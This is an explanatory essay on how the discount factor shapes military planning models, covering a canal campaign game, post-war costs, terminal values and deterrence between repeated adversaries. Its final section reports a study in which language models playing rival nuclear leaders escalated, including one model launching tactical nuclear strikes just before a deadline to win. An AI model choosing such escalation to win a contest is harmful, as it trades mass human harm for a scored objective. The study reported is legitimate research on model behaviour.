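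McCarthy, Dahan and White (2024), in *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare*, model a campaign as a game between two forces. A fictional country, Isthia, controls a canal, and its neighbour, Adversary, has invaded to seize the canal. The sides compete for 22 objectives, including the capital, two airports and control of the airspace. The objectives lie along five lines, and a force can attack an objective only if it holds every objective between that one and its base, because its supplies must get through. At each stage, every air, ground and naval commander on both sides can attack or reinforce one objective.

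Chance decides the battles, but holding other objectives improves the odds. For example, Isthia's coalition has a 20% chance of taking an area in the north-east without support. Controlling the mountain pass, the canal and the northern waters raises this to 53.5%.

Each objective has a loss value, such as 1.5 for the capital and 0.6 for each end of the canal. The loss at each stage is the total value of the objectives Adversary holds. Isthia's coalition tries to minimise the discounted sum of these losses, and Adversary tries to maximise it. With γ = 0.9 per stage, the effective horizon is 10 stages.

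The table shows the expected discounted loss when both sides play as well as they can. The last column assumes that the coalition has first given Isthia a squadron of modern aircraft and trained its ground troops.

| Objectives that Adversary holds at the start | Expected loss | Expected loss after the investment |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 59.22 | 59.04 |
| 10 | 21.92 | 19.99 |
| 7 | 11.48 | 9.75 |
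| None | 3.75 | 3.30 |

The three objectives that separate the two middle rows have a combined loss value of 0.8. If Adversary kept them forever and nothing else changed, they would add 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 to the loss. The actual difference is 10.44, because holding them also helps Adversary take and keep other objectives.

The model gives late losses very little weight. If Adversary takes the capital at stage 30 and keeps it forever, this adds 15 × 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.64 to the loss, only slightly more than the 0.6 added by losing one end of the canal for just the first stage.

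McCarthy and colleagues use γ = 0.9 in every run they report, so their results do not show how the best plan depends on γ. The plans respond strongly to other inputs. When Adversary starts with 10 objectives, its ground commander attacks the northern end of the canal 9.4% of the time without the coalition's investment and 97.7% of the time with it. A different γ could plausibly change the plans as much.

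Testing this would take a lot of computing time. The largest campaign took 2.4 hours to solve at γ = 0.9, even with a faster version of the standard algorithm. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the guaranteed maximum number of sweeps more than tenfold.

### One number for three different things

McCarthy and colleagues justify the discount factor by citing the chance that the conflict ends, attrition and fading political will. A single γ can combine all three if they act independently and at constant rates. For example, if each stage brings a 5% chance of the conflict ending, a 3% loss of strength and a 2% loss of political support, γ is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90. If peace talks then collapse and the chance of the conflict ending falls to zero, γ should rise to 0.95, which doubles the horizon to 20 stages, but a planner can't make that correction from the combined figure alone.

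The constant rates are also unrealistic, in a different way for each reason.

The chance of ending fits the mathematics best. If the conflict ends after each stage with probability 1−γ, whatever the two sides do, then stage t is the last one with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The expected loss at the last stage is therefore

(1−γ) × (L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …)

where Lₜ is the expected loss at stage t. This is 1−γ times the discounted total. When Adversary starts with 10 objectives, the total of 21.92 implies that it will hold objectives worth about 2.19 when the war ends. Minimising the discounted loss is thus the same as minimising the value of what Adversary holds at the end, which is a sensible aim. But this holds only if the chance of ending never changes. In a real war, the fall of the capital could make surrender much more likely.

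McCarthy and colleagues use γ to represent attrition because tracking casualties and equipment would require too many states. They reason that an objective is worth less if the force is worn out by the time it captures it. But a constant γ discounts later stages by the same amount whether a commander attacks or waits, and it doesn't make a worn-out force more likely to lose its next battle.

*The Fighter Problem* (2011) shows how a model can connect attrition to the action. A fighter aircraft with a limited number of missiles meets enemy aircraft one at a time and must decide how many missiles to fire at each. If it fires j missiles, its expected number of kills is

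a(j) + c(j) × expected later kills

where a(j) is the chance of shooting down the present enemy and c(j) is the chance of surviving the encounter. Suppose each missile has a 50% chance of hitting, and the fighter has a 50% chance of surviving if they all miss. Firing one missile gives c = 0.75, and firing three gives c ≈ 0.94. The fighter's choice therefore changes the weight of all its later kills, although firing three missiles also leaves it fewer for later.

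Political will can fade faster on one side than on the other, and the more patient side may try to outlast its opponent. The campaign game excludes this strategy because both sides have the same γ, and McCarthy and colleagues assume that both have an equal desire to end the conflict. They suggest separate discount factors as an extension, but this would require a different solution method because the present one relies on one side's loss always equaling the other's gain. If one side had γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.95, a loss of 1 ten stages away would count as 0.35 for the first side, while the matching gain would count as 0.60 for the second.

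When a country's political will runs out, its army usually withdraws and its opponent keeps the territory. The loss then continues or grows, but an agent with a low γ gives it less weight.

Some military problems do not need γ for these purposes. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) models how to divide interceptors among incoming threats, and some versions of the problem have a fixed deadline. A deadline suits a missile attack, since an interceptor is useless once the missile has landed, but a military campaign rarely has such a clear end.

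### Two plans with different aftermaths

The campaign game counts only who holds each objective, so it leaves out the costs that continue after a war, such as caring for veterans, rebuilding and keeping troops in the country. An example with invented numbers shows how γ affects a plan when the model includes these later costs.

Plan A is a fast offensive that costs 10 a month for 3 months of combat, then 4 a month for 120 months because it leaves the country badly damaged. Plan B is slower and more careful, and costs 10 a month for 8 months, then 1 a month for 120 months. The first month has a weight of 1.

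| γ per month | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 56 | 61 | A |
| 0.95 | 97 | 81 | B |
| 0.99 | 302 | 142 | B |
| 0.999 | 481 | 192 | B |
| 1 | 510 | 200 | B |

Without discounting, plan A costs more than two and a half times as much as plan B. At γ = 0.9, plan A looks cheaper because its 480 in later costs has a present value of only 29. It would still look cheaper even if the costs after combat continued forever.

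The choice switches near γ = 0.922. Compared with plan A, plan B costs 6 more in each of the five months when only plan B is still in combat, then 3 less in each month for almost ten years. The end of that period is too far away to matter near the switching point, so plan B is cheaper when

6(1−γ⁵) < 3γ⁵, or γ > (2/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.922

This has the same form as the earlier break-even formula. The effective horizon at that value is about 13 months.

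The choice of plan also depends on the length of a stage. McCarthy and colleagues don't specify this length, so a planner who copies their γ of 0.9 has to choose one. If a stage is one month, the planner picks plan A. If a stage is three months, the monthly factor is 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 0.965, and the planner picks plan B.

The chance that the war ends can't justify γ = 0.9 for the later costs, because they begin when combat ends.

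### Making the aftermath count

The simplest remedy is to set γ above 0.922 per month. The planner then has to predict each plan's monthly costs for ten years. The most important prediction is how long the aftermath will last. If it lasts equally long under both plans, plan B has the lower undiscounted cost only if the aftermath lasts more than about 17 months. An optimistic forecast that the country will recover within a year would therefore make plan A look better at any γ.

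Another remedy is to model only the combat and add a terminal value, a single amount for the situation at the end of combat. Without one, plan A costs 30 and plan B costs 80 even at γ = 1, because everything after the ceasefire has zero weight. This is an extreme case of the incentive to enter a heavily discounted state.

Suppose the planner sets the terminal cost to the undiscounted total of the later costs, 480 for plan A and 120 for plan B, and keeps γ = 0.9 during combat. The totals are then

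- plan A: 27 + 0.9³ × 480 ≈ 377
- plan B: 57 + 0.9⁸ × 120 ≈ 109

Plan B is now clearly better. But if the planner also uses γ = 0.9 to calculate the terminal costs, they shrink to 40 and 10, and the totals return to 56 and 61.

A large terminal cost can also make a longer war score better. Suppose a third plan has 8 months of combat and the same aftermath as plan A, so it is clearly worse. Its total is 57 + 0.9⁸ × 480 ≈ 264, which is less than plan A's 377, because five more months of combat postpone the terminal cost. At γ = 0.9, another month of combat at a cost of 10 looks worthwhile whenever the terminal cost is above 100. At γ = 0.99, the terminal cost would have to be above 1,000. A planner who adds a terminal value therefore still needs a high γ during combat.

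Setting terminal values requires a forecast of the aftermath for every situation in which combat might end, including those no current plan is meant to reach. The model's state must also record whatever makes the aftermath better or worse. The state in the campaign game records which side holds the capital but not whether the capital is in ruins, so both outcomes would get the same terminal value.

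A terminal cost based only on who holds what would not change the plans in that game if γ is the chance that the war continues. The expected loss at the last stage is 0.1 times the discounted total, so a terminal cost of 50 times the last stage's loss would multiply every plan's total by 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6 and leave the plans' ranking unchanged. To affect the choice, the terminal cost has to depend on something else, such as destroyed homes or the number of wounded.

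A planner can also set a limit on undiscounted harm after the war. With a limit of 200, plan A fails and plan B passes. This requires less precise predictions, since the planner only has to predict whether each plan stays under the limit. But the result depends on the limit. At 100 neither plan passes, while at 500 both pass and a planner with γ = 0.9 picks plan A again.

The planner must also decide whether the limit applies to the average later cost or to every possible outcome. If plan B has a 10% chance of an aftermath as bad as plan A's, its expected later cost is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 480 = 156. It passes if the average must stay below 200, but fails if the cost must stay below 200 in every case. The limit also doesn't distinguish between plans that meet it, so a plan with later costs of 190 passes just as one with later costs of 20 does.

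Finally, the planner can report the undiscounted costs for each year:

| Year | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 84 |
| 2 to 10, each year | 48 | 12 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 |

In this table, plan B costs 18 more in the first year and saves 36 in each of the next nine. The reader doesn't need to choose a γ, but does need to know how reliable the later figures are. Cost ranges for each year would help, because a forecast for year 9 is much less certain than one for year 1.

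A yearly report doesn't change what a planning program searches for. A program that considers thousands of plans at γ = 0.9 might return only plan A, so nobody would see the figures for plan B. Running the search at several discount factors and reporting the best plan from each would make plan B more likely to appear.

None of these remedies corrects a bad forecast. If the planner wrongly expects plan A to leave the country in good condition, a higher γ only gives more weight to the error. A terminal value or a limit would rely on the same wrong forecast.

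### Restraint between adversaries who meet repeatedly

The discount factor, γ, can also affect whether a war starts. Two countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time have a reason to hold back, because an attack today can bring years of retaliation. How much the threat of retaliation deters them depends on γ.

Suppose that at each stage both countries choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets x. If only one attacks, it gets y and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets z, where y > x > z > 0. If there is only one stage, each country does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

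Now suppose they meet at every stage forever, and each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks at every later stage. Holding back is worth x/(1−γ). A surprise attack is worth y now and z at every later stage, or y + γz/(1−γ). Holding back is at least as good when

γ ≥ (y−x)/(y−z)

With x = 3, y = 10 and z = 1, the threshold for γ is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. At γ = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and attacking 19. At γ = 0.7, holding back is worth 10 and attacking 12.3, so the threat of retaliation no longer prevents an attack.

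The relevant γ includes the chance that the relationship continues. If a country with a γ of 0.9 comes to believe its rival has a 15% chance of collapsing at each stage, its combined factor is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. This is just below the threshold, so the country no longer has enough reason to hold back.

Slow retaliation also raises the threshold. If the victim needs d stages to detect an attack and respond, the attacker gets y for d stages, and the condition becomes

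γᵈ ≥ (y−x)/(y−z)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 0.88 for a delay of two stages and 0.92 for three. Two countries with γ = 0.9 can therefore maintain peace in this way if they respond within two stages, but not if they need three.

Peace isn't guaranteed even when γ is above the threshold. If each country expects the other to attack at every stage, attacking is the best response at any γ. And if a surprise attack would destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, z could be larger than x for the attacker. The threshold would then be above 1, so no amount of patience would prevent the attack.

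*The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) gives another reason why patience can encourage cooperation. In its model, countries can use power to strengthen or weaken each other, and a country that receives help gains more power than the giver loses. A short-sighted country prefers to receive help and give none, but a far-sighted one gives some back because its partners then grow and can help it more. This does not depend on fear of retaliation, since each country evaluates an arrangement as if nobody's behaviour will change.

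Patience can support war in the same model. When several weaker countries rebel against a dominant one, they all lose power in the fighting but are better off by their own measure once they defeat it. Poulshock uses a discount factor of 0.9 and says he chose his parameter values because they "seemed to give rise to the desired behavior". The model therefore illustrates how patience could matter, but is not evidence about how real countries behave.

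The argument for restraint also fails if both sides know which stage will be the last. Nobody can retaliate after that stage, so both attack in it. Since they will attack then anyway, the threat of doing so can't deter an attack in the stage before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, so both sides attack from the start, even at γ = 1. It doesn't apply if every stage has the same chance of being the last, because another stage may always follow.

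### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline may change how language models behave in a simulated war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, from surrender to full nuclear war. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. A side won immediately if its lead grew large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

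Nine of the 21 games were open-ended, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended and deadline games. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models, where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest score per game had a median of 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In deadline games the median was 900, between a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning. It reached full nuclear war twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme.

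In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes at turn 19. Its stated aim was to force a halt before turn 20. This fits the argument about a known last stage, since the opponent had almost no time left to respond. The rules also encouraged a late gamble, because territory at the deadline decided the winner and nothing afterwards counted.

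But the deadline may not have caused the whole change. The open-ended and deadline games used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scenario from that of the deadline. In one deadline scenario, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the government. Those details could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline.

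The models knew that the open-ended games would also stop, after 40 turns, so by the argument about a known last stage, restraint should have failed there too. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early, which the approach of the final turn does not easily explain. Claude's highest scores had a median of about 850 in both types of game, so a deadline does not affect every model in the same way. With only a few games per model, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

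These results are evidence about horizons, not discounting. Payne changed the description of the crisis and the turn at which play stopped. He did not set a discount factor or train the models on the game, so the results cannot show what γ, if any, was used to train GPT-5.2, or whether a different γ would have made it more restrained. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the deadline by running each scenario with and without one and keeping everything else the same.
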